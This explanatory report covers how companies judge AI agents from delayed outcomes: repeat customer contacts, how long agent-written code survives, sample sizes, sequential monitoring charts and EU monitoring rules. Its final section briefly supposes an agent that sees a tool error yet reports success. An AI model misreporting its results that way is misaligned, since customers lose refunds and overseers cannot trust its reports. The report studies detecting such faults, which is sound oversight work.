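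Yom-Tov and Mandelbaum tested the model in a detailed simulation of an Israeli emergency ward, where patients see a doctor, leave for tests and come back. The researchers set the number of doctors for each hour to try to keep patients' chance of waiting constant. At one staffing level, the actual chance typically missed the target by about 6 percentage points with their model and 13 points with a model that ignored the gaps between visits. The simpler model's errors were mostly in timing, with doctors' shifts starting and ending too early.

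A bad new agent's effect on the workload is delayed, as it is with complaints. Suppose a company gets 100 new contacts an hour, and 10% of all contacts lead to another three days later, so it handles 111 an hour in total. It then switches to an agent with a return rate of 30%. The total stays at 111 for the first three days, because the customers who return in that time had dealt with the old agent. It then rises to 133, reaches 140 after six days and settles at 143.

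### Speed multiplied by resolution

If customers with unresolved problems get in touch again, the number of contacts a worker handles per hour is a poor measure of how much the worker gets done. De Véricourt and Zhou multiply it by the share of contacts the worker resolves to get the number of problems solved per hour. The table compares an AI agent that takes six minutes per contact and resolves 60% with a human worker who resolves 90% at three different speeds.

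| | Contacts per hour | Share resolved | Problems solved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent, 6 minutes | 10 | 60% | 6.0 |
| Human, 8 minutes | 7.5 | 90% | 6.75 |
| Human, 9 minutes | 6.67 | 90% | 6.0 |
| Human, 10 minutes | 6 | 90% | 5.4 |

The human solves more problems per hour if their contacts each take less than nine minutes, which is one and a half times as long as the agent's.

De Véricourt and Zhou used this number to decide which worker should take the next call in a center where workers differ in speed and in how often they resolve a problem. They wanted to minimize the average time a customer spends waiting and talking, including repeat calls. Their main result is that a call should go to the worker who solves the most problems per hour whenever that worker is free.

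If that worker is busy, it may be better to keep the customer waiting than to use someone else. Suppose one worker solves six problems an hour and another solves two. A customer at the front of the queue will probably finish sooner by waiting for the first worker, but when the queue is long, it is better to use both. For a center with two workers, de Véricourt and Zhou proved that the best policy uses the one who resolves problems more slowly only when the queue exceeds a certain length. In larger examples, a simple version of this policy was nearly optimal in every case they tried.

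The calculation is different for AI agents because a company can usually run as many copies as it needs, so only human time is scarce. Suppose the agent in the table takes all 100 new contacts an hour, and the 40 customers it fails go to humans, who take ten minutes per contact and resolve 90%. The humans handle 40/0.9, or about 44 contacts an hour, which keeps 7.4 of them busy. Without the agent, they would handle 111 contacts, which would keep 18.5 busy. The agent therefore saves human time even though it fails 40% of customers. It would increase human work only if the cases it failed took humans more than 25 minutes per contact, perhaps because they had to undo its mistakes.

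Customers have to make 144 contacts an hour instead of 111, assuming that they all keep trying when the agent fails to help them. A company that counts only its own costs could therefore prefer an agent that makes its customers' lives harder.

Real companies also receive many types of request. *Routing to Manage Resolution and Waiting Time in Call Centers* (Mehrotra, Ross and colleagues, 2012) gives each worker a separate speed and resolution probability for each type of call, and compares routing rules in simulations based on data from a medium-sized financial company. Managers often have to balance resolution against waiting time, because sending every call to the worker most likely to resolve it can leave customers waiting while other workers are free.

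Mehrotra and colleagues also distinguish a worker's chance of resolving a given type of call from the center's overall resolution rate, which depends on who gets which calls. Suppose an agent resolves 95% of delivery questions and 60% of refund disputes, and the company receives equal numbers of both. If the agent handles both, the overall rate is 77.5%. If humans who resolve 90% take over the refund disputes, the overall rate rises to 92.5%, although the agent is no better at either task.

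### When hurrying backfires

Workers often speed up when a queue builds, and some of the customers they rush come back. Hospitals face the same problem when they run short of beds. In *An Econometric Analysis of Patient Flows in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit*, Kc and Terwiesch (2012) found that patients were likely to leave intensive care early when the unit was nearly full, and that early discharge made them more likely to need readmission.

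Kc and Terwiesch added up each patient's total use of the unit and found that discharging less severely ill patients early freed capacity. Among severely ill patients, readmissions rose when the unit was short of beds, which reduced its effective capacity at the busiest times.

An invented example shows how both can happen. Sending a patient home from the unit one day early frees one bed-day. If this raises a mildly ill patient's chance of returning by 10 percentage points and a return takes four days, the added returns use 0.4 bed-days on average, so the unit gains 0.6. If it raises a severely ill patient's chance by 30 points and a return takes five days, the added returns use 1.5 bed-days on average, so the unit loses 0.5. This counts only bed-days, not harm to the patient.

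*When to Use Speedup* (Chan, Yom-Tov and Escobar, 2014) analyzes what happens when all workers hurry whenever the number of customers passes a threshold. The effect on the queue depends on whether hurrying raises or lowers the number of problems solved per hour. Suppose a worker normally handles six contacts an hour and resolves 80% of them, which is 4.8 problems an hour, and under pressure handles 7.5 contacts. Resolving 70% of those would solve 5.25 problems an hour and shorten the queue, while resolving only 60% would solve 4.5 and lengthen it.

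In the second case, a center can get stuck at the hurried pace. With 22 workers and 100 new customers an hour, the team can solve 105.6 problems an hour at the normal pace but only 99 when it hurries. When a burst of calls makes the workers hurry, more customers come back and the queue keeps growing, so the workers keep hurrying.

With somewhat more staff, the queue stops growing, but the center can settle into either a normal state or a hurried one. In one simulation by Chan and colleagues, about 24 customers at a time were waiting or in service in the normal state, and about 40 in the hurried state. Staff began hurrying when that number reached 35. The system ran normally for about 220 days before a chance run of events pushed it into the hurried state. In a variant that gave returning customers priority, the system spent nearly five months in the hurried state before recovering by chance.

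This complicates the use of repeat contacts as evidence, because they can jump and stay high when neither the workers nor the customers have changed. If a company had installed a new version of its AI agent that week, an auditor comparing the months before and after might well blame the new version. The agent could also be the real cause, even if it fails few customers, because those few may be enough to make the human team start hurrying. The auditor could check whether repeat contacts also rose among customers who dealt only with humans, and whether those conversations got shorter.

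### When a repeat contact is no sign of failure

Some returns are part of doing the job properly. In Yom-Tov and Mandelbaum's emergency ward, patients saw a doctor an average of 2.6 to 4.4 times, depending on the type of patient, largely because doctors had sent them for tests. A support agent may ask a customer to come back with a photograph of a damaged parcel, or to write again if a delivery hasn't arrived by Friday. The company can leave these returns out of its count if the agent records that it asked for them.

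Some customers return because of something the agent couldn't have known, such as a courier losing a parcel after the case closed, or because they have a new question. A company can roughly estimate how many unrelated contacts to expect. If its customers get in touch about once every 100 days, about 3% will do so in any three-day period. If 8% of customers return within three days of a case, then about 5 percentage points of that would be connected to the first case. The true figure may be lower, since someone who has just placed an order has more reasons than usual to get in touch. Reading a sample of the second conversations gives a better estimate.

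If the company only wants to compare two versions of an agent, assigning customers at random evens out the unrelated contacts between them, but one version can still get more repeat contacts because it was right. For example, if it correctly refuses more refunds outside the shop's policy, more of its customers will come back to argue. Reviewers would still need to read repeat contacts from both versions and check whether the first answer was correct.

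## Does code written by AI agents hold up after it is accepted?

In the projects researchers have studied, code from AI agents generally lasts about as long as human code before someone changes it. It may need more bug fixes, but the studies disagree. For one agent, Devin, researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same data by measuring change in different ways. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because code that nobody uses can go unchanged for years.

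### What the records contain

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which stores every saved change (a commit) with its date, its author and the lines it affected. To propose a change, a person or agent opens a pull request, which others can review. If they accept it, someone merges it into the main version. A later commit that undoes the change is called a revert.

Unlike complaints, later changes to code are recorded automatically, so for any line an agent added, an analyst can find the commit that changed it or confirm that it is still there. Lines that nobody has changed yet are censored in the statistical sense, because they may still be changed later.

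Establishing who wrote the code is hard. Researchers usually recognize an agent's work by an account name, a label or a co-author line in the commit message, but people can use AI without leaving any of these. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) estimated that 5.5% of the supposedly human pull requests in its data showed signs of AI-written code or descriptions, and the true share is probably higher.

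### Cursor's Keep Rate

Cursor, which sells a coding agent, uses these later changes to judge its product. Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* defines the "Keep Rate" as the share of an agent's proposed code changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. If an agent proposes 200 lines, and 180 remain after a day and 150 after a month, its Keep Rate is 90% at one day and 75% at one month. Cursor treats a low rate as a sign that users had to correct the code or ask the agent to try again.

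The Keep Rate counts code from the moment the agent proposes it, including code the user throws away at once. Studies of merged code start after reviewers have rejected some of the worst work.

Cursor runs different versions of the software around its models side by side on real work and compares their Keep Rates. This is a good use of the measure because the versions should get similar users and projects, so unused code or a fast-growing project should affect their rates about equally. Cursor also has a language model read each user's reply, since a user who moves on to the next feature is probably satisfied and one who pastes in an error report probably isn't.

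### Studies of merged code

Comparing agents with people is harder, because they may work on different things. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and Shihab (2026) tested the fear that teams accept AI-written code quickly and soon replace it. They used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests from five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. In the first version of the study, from January 2026, developers had changed or deleted 53.9% of the agents' lines and 69.3% of the human lines by the end of 2025.

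In a revised version, covering 648,959 lines in 215 projects, the figures are 28.0% and 34.5%. Developers were 17% less likely to change agent-written lines than human-written lines of the same age in the same project (a hazard ratio of 0.83). This difference was statistically significant when every pull request had equal weight, regardless of length, but not when every line had equal weight.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code merged in 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Agent and human code changed at similar overall rates, but agent code received bug fixes and other corrections at a 46% higher rate. In months after agents had contributed a larger share of a project's code, the project also needed more corrections, including some by human developers.

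*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) found that files created by agents received fewer bug fixes than files created by people, 181 compared with 284. The study compared 508 files of each kind from the same 100 projects and followed each file for at least six months. One possible reason for the conflict with Xia and Miller is that Sawada and colleagues counted commits to whole files, while Xia and Miller followed individual lines. Counting commits gives a one-line fix the same weight as a 500-line fix, but following lines does not. Sawada and colleagues also left out Codex because they could not reliably identify its commits.

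Reverts are rarer than ordinary changes but more likely to mean that something went wrong. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) found reverts within 90 days of merging for 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, 11.5% of human ones and 14.5% of Devin's. The revert rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ clearly from the human rate.

Two features of the method weaken these comparisons. First, Kraishan searched for revert messages among later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. This search could count a revert of someone else's change to that file, and it would miss code that a developer rewrote without a revert message. Second, the human pull requests came only from 810 projects that agents had also worked on, and those projects contained 9,750 agent pull requests in total. The revert figure for Codex alone covers 17,756 pull requests, so at least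 8,000 of them came from other projects, where developers may revert code less often.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used a software company's internal records to study 802 developers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026, merged pull requests per developer had almost doubled, and the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The share of pull requests that developers reverted stayed flat, as did the rate of later fixes.

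This is encouraging, although reverting the same share of twice as many pull requests still means twice as many reverts. Each of the company's reviewers also handled about twice as many pull requests as before, which left less time for each one. They increasingly approved pull requests without comment, so fewer people may have been looking for mistakes.

### The same code, analyzed 88 ways

These studies used different code and different methods, and either difference could explain why their results disagree. Rahman and Shihab, joined by Begoug, took the code from *Will It Survive?* and varied the method. They started with 854,139 lines that 2,802 pull requests had added to 215 projects, and followed those lines until the end of 2025. Most of their 88 analyses use fewer lines because they exclude some files or use a sample.

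Half of the analyses compare human code with code from Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks by itself. The other 44 compare human code with code from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which the researchers call human-supervised. In 24 of these, the supervised agents' code lasted longer than human code. In 19 there was no clear difference, and in one, developers changed the agents' code sooner. The advantage came mainly from Copilot. Within the same projects, developers were about a third less likely to change a line from Copilot than a line written by a human.

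For Devin, the result depended on how the researchers calculated uncertainty:

| Code compared | How uncertainty was calculated | Devin's code lasted longer | No clear difference | Devin's code changed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across all projects | Lines treated as independent | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Across all projects | Clustered by pull request | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Across all projects | Clustered by project | 1 | 18 | 3 |
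| Within the same projects | Lines treated as independent | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Within the same projects | Clustered by pull request | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Within the same projects | Clustered by project | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Lines in the same project tend to change together, so they are not independent evidence. Suppose an agent has written 1,000 lines in each of ten projects. Developers on one project switch to a different library and rewrite all 1,000 lines, while the other nine projects keep theirs, so 10% of the agent's lines have changed. If an analyst treats the 10,000 lines as independent, the standard error, which measures how much the estimate could vary by chance, is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. But the lines in each project changed or survived together, so the sample is effectively ten projects. Replacing 10,000 with 10 gives a standard error of 9.5 points, which makes the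 10% figure a poor guide to other projects.

Real projects vary just as much. In one of the 215, developers had changed 17% of the lines supervised agents wrote and 93% of the lines humans wrote. In another, they had changed 73% of the agents' lines and 1% of the humans' lines.

Clustering by project means working out the uncertainty from the differences between projects. In the basic comparison of all lines, Devin's estimated hazard ratio was 0.896, and the 95% confidence interval is

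0.896 × exp(±1.96 × standard error),

where the standard error is that of the ratio's logarithm. Treating lines as independent gives a standard error of 0.008 and a range of 0.88 to 0.91, which makes it look certain that Devin's code lasts longer. Clustering by project gives a standard error of 0.38 and a range of 0.43 to 1.89. Developers might therefore change Devin's code less than half as often as human code, or almost twice as often.

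Rahman and colleagues also checked how many results could arise by chance. They shuffled the authorship labels on the pull requests 500 times and repeated the analyses each time. With clustering by project, 35% of the shuffles had at least three of the 22 comparisons across all projects showing "Devin" code changing sooner. Without clustering, 8.6% of the shuffles had at least 15. The analyses reuse the same code and tend to be wrong together, so agreement among 15 of the 22 is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

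These results don't show that Devin's code lasts as long as human code. Only 31 projects contained both, so the comparison within projects could reliably detect a difference only if developers changed Devin's code at less than a third, or more than three times, the rate at which they changed human code.

### Other choices that affect the result

A single large pull request can skew the results when every line counts equally. One from Devin added 36,537 lines, of which developers changed only 4.8%, and it made up 42% of Devin's lines in the study. Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90 when every line counted equally, 1.19 when every pull request did and 1.56 when every block of consecutive lines did. Leaving out that one pull request raised the ratio for lines to 1.42. Counting lines helps a company estimate how much code it will have to rewrite, and counting pull requests helps it estimate how often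 the agent's work will need changing.

Some files change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. Programmers copy outside code into a project or generate files automatically, and later replace those files whole. Nearly all such lines in this dataset came from human pull requests, most of them from one file. When these lines were included, 46.5% of human lines changed, compared with 25% without them, and Devin's hazard ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.39.

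The method used to track a line can also report changes that never happened. If a developer inserts a line at the top of a file, everything below moves down by one, and a program that checks line 50 finds what used to be line 49. In a manual check, only 36% of the changes reported by a method based on line numbers were real, compared with 99% for a method that follows the line itself. The first version of *Will It Survive?* seems to have identified lines by number, which probably explains much of the drop in its figures after revision.

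Analysts usually infer the reason for a change from the commit message, which can mislead them. For example, a commit with the message "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow" only restyled 128 lines that Devin had written, but a rule that searches for the word "fix" would count it as a bug fix. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement with human labels was 0.38 for keyword rules and about 0.7 for language models. Agreement between two people was 0.68.

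Rahman and colleagues used the language models' labels, corrected for their errors, to estimate that about a quarter of the commits that changed earlier code were bug fixes, whether an agent or a human had written that code. They also tried a design like Xia and Miller's and found that agent code had a hazard ratio for corrections of 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models. Neither result was statistically significant.

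The higher figure is close to what Xia and Miller found. Their classifier also agreed with human labels much better than these keyword rules did, with agreement of 0.94 on a sample of 100 commits. So it is still plausible that agent code needs more corrections, but the new analysis does not confirm it.

The comparison can also depend on the code's age when it is checked. After 30 days, 88.8% of the supervised agents' lines were unchanged, compared with 90.4% of human lines. The order reversed 45 to 60 days after merging. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the Keep Rate could be higher for people at one month and higher for the agents at four months.

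Rahman and colleagues turned their results into a checklist for future studies:

1. Follow each line through moves and renames, and repeat the analysis with a second tracking method.
2. Leave out copied and generated files, keep all the other lines, and report results both per line and per pull request.
3. Report each type of change separately, and check whether the result holds when only changes to the code's structure count.
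4. Classify the reasons for changes with language models instead of keywords, and test the models against human labels.
5. Compare code within the same projects, and state the smallest difference that the study could detect.
6. Cluster the uncertainty by project.
7. State how long the study followed the code, and repeat the analysis with a longer period.
8. Explain how the study identified who made each change, and report an agent's changes to its own code separately.
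9. Check whether the hazard ratio changes as the code ages.
10. Publish the results for every reasonable combination of these choices.

### Why code lasts and why it changes

Better measurement would show how long code lasts, but not how good it is. Sawada and colleagues warn that developers may leave agents' files alone because they find them hard to understand or because the product doesn't use them. Suppose an agent writes a payment page and a tool for exporting reports, each 1,000 lines long. Customers use the payment page constantly, so developers keep improving it and rewrite 300 lines, which gives it a Keep Rate of 70%. The export tool doesn't work, but nobody has tried it, so its code is unchanged and its Keep Rate is 100%.

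Evidence suggests that code's survival depends heavily on which file it is in. Test files, which check that the rest of the program works, contained 35.6% of the supervised agents' lines but only 24.1% of human lines, and Rahman and Shihab found that developers change test code later than other code. They also tried to predict which files agents had worked on would change. A simple model that used only a file's size and recent history had an AUC of 0.78, compared with about 0.70 for models that used the code itself.

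Code may also change because a project is growing. In Sawada and colleagues' study, new features were the most common reason for changes to the agents' files, at 22% of commits, compared with 15% for human files. The agents may have left out things users needed, or their files may have belonged to parts of the product that developers were still building.

Some early changes continue the original task. When Devin changed its own merged code, it typically did so within three days. Rahman and colleagues examined 20 of these changes and found that 14 belonged to the same piece of work or were the next step in a series. Counting them as rework would penalize an agent for splitting a large job into small pull requests, which are easier to review.

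Human developers did most of the later work on agents' code, making 83% of the later commits to agents' files in Sawada and colleagues' study and 88% of the commits that changed agents' lines in the 88-analysis study. If people find agent code unusually hard to work with, it could take a lot of work to maintain even if it rarely changes.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an experiment with 151 people, most of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application with an AI assistant, and others did the same task without one. New developers then extended the resulting code without AI, each working on a randomly assigned version. As He and colleagues note, the trial found no maintainability penalty. Developers who extended the AI-assisted code did not differ significantly in speed or code quality from those who extended the other code.

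The trial provides some evidence against the idea that AI-written code lasts because people find it too hard to change. However, it involved people working with an assistant on a small task. Code that an agent writes alone, in a large project that nobody fully understands, could be harder to extend.

Security flaws are another reason not to equate survival with quality, because a vulnerable line counts as surviving until someone finds the problem. The studies conflict here too. Xia and Miller found that agents' contributions introduced more security weaknesses than human ones, while Kraishan found risky patterns in a smaller share of agents' pull requests (2.9%) than of human ones (4.6%). But Kraishan searched only for a short list of patterns in three programming languages, whereas Xia and Miller used dedicated security scanners.

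Following individual lines of code misses some problems that affect a whole project. Complex code, for example, can delay work on everything around it even if nobody changes it. A 2025 study led by Hao He, who also led the study of the company that doubled its output, examined 807 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor. Sawada and colleagues report that warnings from code-checking tools rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%. According to Xia and Miller's summary, the projects sped up at first, but the added complexity and warnings persisted and eventually slowed development.

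## When is the evidence strong enough to judge an agent?

A company with outcome data on an agent can keep the agent, restrict it to certain cases, investigate further or withdraw it. The evidence it needs depends on how much harm a wrong choice would do. Suppose withdrawing a new refund agent would cost a shop $2,000 a month in slower service. If the agent is worse than the old one, keeping it would cost $5,000 a month in extra complaints. The shop should withdraw the agent if the chance that it is worse exceeds 2,000/5,000, or 40%. If keeping a worse agent would cost $100,000 a month, any chance above 2% would be enough.

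Restricting an agent requires less evidence than withdrawing it, because a restriction disrupts the shop's work less and is easy to undo. The shop could send refunds above $200 to human workers until it knows more outcomes. Investigating makes sense only if the findings could change what the shop does next.

### How many cases a comparison needs

To compare complaint rates, an analyst first chooses two error rates. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of finding a difference when there is none. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. If the two versions have complaint rates p₁ and p₂, each needs about

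n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power.

Detecting a rise from 3% to 4% takes about 5,300 cases per version. A rise to 6% takes about 750, while a rise to 3.5% takes 19,700. A shop with 300 cases a month, split evenly between two versions, would need almost three years to detect the rise to 4%.

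The shop must also wait for outcomes. A shorter observation window reduces the wait but misses some complaints, so the shop needs more cases. The table compares two windows for the rise from 3% to 4%, assuming that complaints about both versions take 20 days on average to arrive and follow the exponential pattern.

| Observation window | Complaints counted | Cases per version | Total time at 100 cases a day per version | Total time at 500 cases a day per version |
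|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 50% | 10,800 | 122 days | 36 days |
| 46 days | 90% | 5,900 | 105 days | 58 days |

The busier shop gets its answer sooner with the short window, and the quieter shop with the long one.

The formula also assumes that cases are independent. If a broken refund tool causes 40 complaints in one afternoon, the complaints are closer to one piece of evidence than to 40.

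A record with no harms is weak evidence about rare harms unless it covers many cases. If an agent causes a serious harm in 0.3% of cases, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 cases is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean record of 1,000 cases can't rule out that rate, which would mean 3,000 serious harms in a million cases. When no harms are seen, the upper limit on the harm rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases without a single harm. If only a quarter of harmed customers report the harm, the limit is four times as high.

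### Monitoring as outcomes arrive

A shop that waits for the full sample may leave a bad agent in use for months. Running the same test every week instead creates more chances for a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows a check after every case. It compares two hypotheses, for example that complaints are as frequent as expected or that their odds have doubled. (The odds are the chance of a complaint divided by the chance of no complaint.) The analyst keeps a running score, the logarithm of how much more probable the results are under the second hypothesis. If a case has an expected complaint probability of p, the score changes by

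ln 2 − ln(1 + p) if there is a complaint, and

−ln(1 + p) if there is none.

When p is 3%, a complaint adds 0.66 and a case without one subtracts 0.03, so one complaint cancels out about 22 good cases.

Using a different p for each case adjusts for case mix. For a difficult case with a 20% expected probability of a complaint, a complaint adds only 0.51 and a good outcome subtracts 0.18. An agent therefore gets less blame for failing at hard cases and more credit for handling them well.

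The expected probabilities have to be up to date. *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* reports on 3,983 heart surgery patients, of whom 7.0% died. That was 26% below the rate a standard risk score predicted, so deaths could have risen by about a third before reaching the predicted level. A company that takes its expected complaint rate from an older, weaker agent would also be slow to notice that a new one was getting worse.

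The analyst stops when the score crosses a limit. *Severe head injury in children*, a study of intensive care, gives limits of ±4.6 for error rates of 1% and ±2.9 for 5%. With an expected complaint rate of 3%, the test with 1% error rates would take about 450 cases on average to detect a doubling of the odds. A single test at the end, with the same error rates, would need about 1,100 cases.

A score that keeps falling while an agent performs well can hide a later decline in performance. If an agent handles 2,000 cases at the expected complaint rate and nobody stops the test, its score falls to about −17. If the odds of a complaint then double, the score needs about 2,000 more cases to climb to 4.6. A cumulative-sum chart avoids this by resetting the score to zero whenever it would go negative. *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance* notes that such charts are good at detecting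 small, persistent changes.

### The price of false alarms

A chart that resets has no threshold for clearing the agent, so it will eventually raise a false alarm. The 1% and 5% error rates therefore no longer apply. The relevant measure is how long the chart usually runs before an alarm, estimated here for an expected complaint rate of 3%.

| Alarm limit | Average cases to detect doubled odds | Average cases before a false alarm | False alarms at 200 cases a day |
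|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 200 | 2,000 | Every 10 days |
| 4.6 | 350 | 13,000 | Every two months |

The higher limit delays detection by about 150 cases but makes false alarms more than six times rarer. Even so, a company with 50 such agents would get a false alarm almost every day. If each alarm takes a reviewer two days to check, staff may start ignoring them.

Companies also waste effort when they look for a cause behind every bad week. *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons*, an article in *The Lancet*, recommends the control charts of the engineer Walter Shewhart, which separate routine variation (common causes) from signs that something unusual has happened (special causes). An agent with 2,000 cases a week and a complaint rate of 3% will average about 60 complaints a week, and chance alone will usually keep the number between 37 and 83. A week with 70 complaints therefore needs no special explanation.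 If 60 is too many, the company has to change how the agent works, because studying the worst weeks within the usual range won't lower the average. A week with 100 complaints probably has a specific cause that someone can find.

For rare events, Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011) recommend adding up evidence over time instead of examining each year separately. An agent that causes three serious errors a year when one is expected may never have a year bad enough to stand out.

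Because complaints arrive late, the chart should compare the complaints so far with the number expected from cases of that age. For a doubling of the complaint rate, the score is approximately

0.69 × complaints so far − complaints expected so far.

Suppose 1,000 cases closed two weeks ago, and the shop expects 30 complaints in total, 15 of them by now. If 20 have arrived, the score is 13.8 − 15 = −1.2. If 30 have arrived, it is 20.7 − 15 = 5.7, which is above both alarm limits. An agent whose customers complain sooner, but no more often, could also set off this alarm. *The STRAND Chart* presents another kind of control chart for delayed outcomes, based on how long patients survive.

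### Bristol and Shipman

Two British medical scandals made these methods better known. Too many children died after heart surgery in Bristol, and Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered patients. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied the test to past records from both cases to see whether it could have given a warning. The Shipman analysis used the records of patients aged 65 and over. The paper also applied the test to records of adult heart surgery.

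This kind of reconstruction makes detection look easier than it would have been. The researchers knew which hospital and which doctor to examine, but a health service would have had to monitor everyone. If it had tested 10,000 family doctors with a 1% chance of a false alarm for each, it would have flagged about 100 innocent doctors along with Shipman. Investigators would then have needed a way to distinguish him from the others, since a doctor with many patients in nursing homes can also have a high death rate.

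Researchers can also choose the age group, comparison rate and alarm limit after they know what happened, and each choice can move the date of the alarm. A test can give a warning only if someone is collecting data on deaths and expected death rates at the time and has the authority to act on it.

A test on many hospitals is more informative about false alarms. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied the method to 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2007. Over 83 hospital-years (one hospital observed for one year), the method raised six alerts at three hospitals. The state's public reports had identified five cases of unusually high mortality at two hospitals, so the method flagged at least one hospital that the state had not. The researchers treated the state's findings as correct and therefore had to count that alert as false, although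 the state could have missed a real problem. This study was also retrospective, but nobody had picked the hospitals because of a scandal.

### When the agent changes before the evidence arrives

If a company replaces its AI agent every month, delayed outcomes arrive too late to help it decide whether to keep the old version. The evidence still helps the company find customers to compensate, and it may reveal a fault that the new version shares.

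The company has to attribute each complaint to the version that handled the case. If a shop switches to a new version on June 1 and complaints take about three weeks to arrive, most of the complaints in early June are about the old version. Grouping complaints by the date they arrive would wrongly attribute these to the new version.

Keeping the old version on a small share of cases gives the company a comparison from the same period. If the shop randomly sends 5% of cases to the old version, detecting a rise from 3% to 4% takes about 49,000 cases in total, compared with 10,600 for an even split. At 1,000 cases a day, that is seven weeks instead of eleven days, plus the wait for complaints. But only about 2,400 customers get the old version, which matters if the new one is probably better. The shop must keep the old version's instructions in line with current policy, or the old version will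 start making new mistakes.

A company can also pool data from related versions. Suppose a new version has drawn 12 complaints in 200 cases, or 6%, while earlier versions averaged 3%. If the analyst gives the earlier record the same weight as 400 cases, it contributes 12 complaints, and the combined estimate is 24/600, or 4%. The more similar the past versions were to one another, the more weight their record should get.

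Pooling evidence across versions becomes risky when an update changes something important. If three versions each have a complaint rate of 3% and a fourth has 6%, the average across equal numbers of cases is 3.75%, which makes the fourth look much better than it is. Pooling by component is safer. An evaluator can combine evidence about a refund tool from four versions that all use it, even if their language models differ.

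All of this requires logs that survive as long as outcomes can arrive. For each case, the company should store:

- identifiers that match the case to later complaints, appeals and repairs
- the exact model, instructions, tools and company policy in use
- the chance that the case had of going to each version
- the agent's messages and tool calls, including what the tools returned

### What teams do about slow feedback

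For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed people working on 86 systems in use or in pilot tests. Teams with coding agents could check results quickly by running the code, but most other teams had no fast automatic check. A team whose agents handle insurance approvals learned about mistakes only from later consequences, such as financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

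Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers. They relied on live comparisons between versions, user feedback and monitoring. Human checking was the most common method in the survey, used for 74% of the systems with a response to that question. Some teams also had experts review a random sample of the answers an AI judge had rated with high confidence, which can reveal mistakes long before a customer complains.

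Pan and colleagues suggest that slow feedback may influence which agents companies build. A company can measure time saved almost immediately, but it needs much longer to show that an agent reduces risk. Of the people surveyed, 80% said their organizations used agents to increase productivity and only 12% mentioned reducing risk.

At least one team ran old models alongside new ones because upgrades broke its existing processes. This setup could also provide a comparison group if the team assigned cases to models at random. The interviews and survey took place between April and November 2025, and many participants came from the researchers' own networks, so the percentages may not describe companies today.

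### Monitoring duties in EU law

*Article 72* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to monitor them after sale. Providers are broadly the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. They must actively and systematically collect, document and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also examine how it interacts with other AI systems. The effort should be proportionate to the risk, and each provider needs a written monitoring plan.

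The word "actively" in Article 72 suggests that waiting for complaints would not be enough. But it doesn't set a sample size, an observation window or a complaint rate at which a provider must withdraw a system. Some of the data may come from the companies that use the system. For example, the maker of an interview agent would need employers' records to find out how long the people the agent interviewed stayed in their jobs.

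The European Commission says the Act's rules for AI systems also cover agents. An agent that assesses job applicants would probably count as high-risk, because employment is one of the areas the Act lists. The shop's refund agent probably would not. In *Omnibus VII*, slides that the Council of the EU circulated in 2025, the Commission gives customer service chatbots as an example of systems that are not high-risk.

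Article 72 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but it has no practical effect yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept that start date but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as employment and education, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until the rules start, no company legally has a high-risk system. The Commission's slides give this explanation for a different article of the Act, but it also applies to Article 72.

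The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by September 2, 2027. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

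### From an alarm to the logs

Outcomes alone can't establish intent. If more customers complain about missing refunds, the refund tool may be failing without an error message, or the agent may be seeing an error and claiming success anyway. The complaints look the same in both cases, but the logs show whether the agent received an error. Even with the logs, it may still be unclear whether the agent's false statement was deliberate, since they record what it did and wrote, and its written reasoning can be incomplete.

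An alarm also can't detect harm that leaves no record, such as a wrongly refused refund that the customer accepts. An alarm can come too late for rare disasters, because the first recorded event may be the one the company needed to prevent. For these, a company has to test the agent in simulations and limit what it can do, for example by capping how much money it can move without approval.

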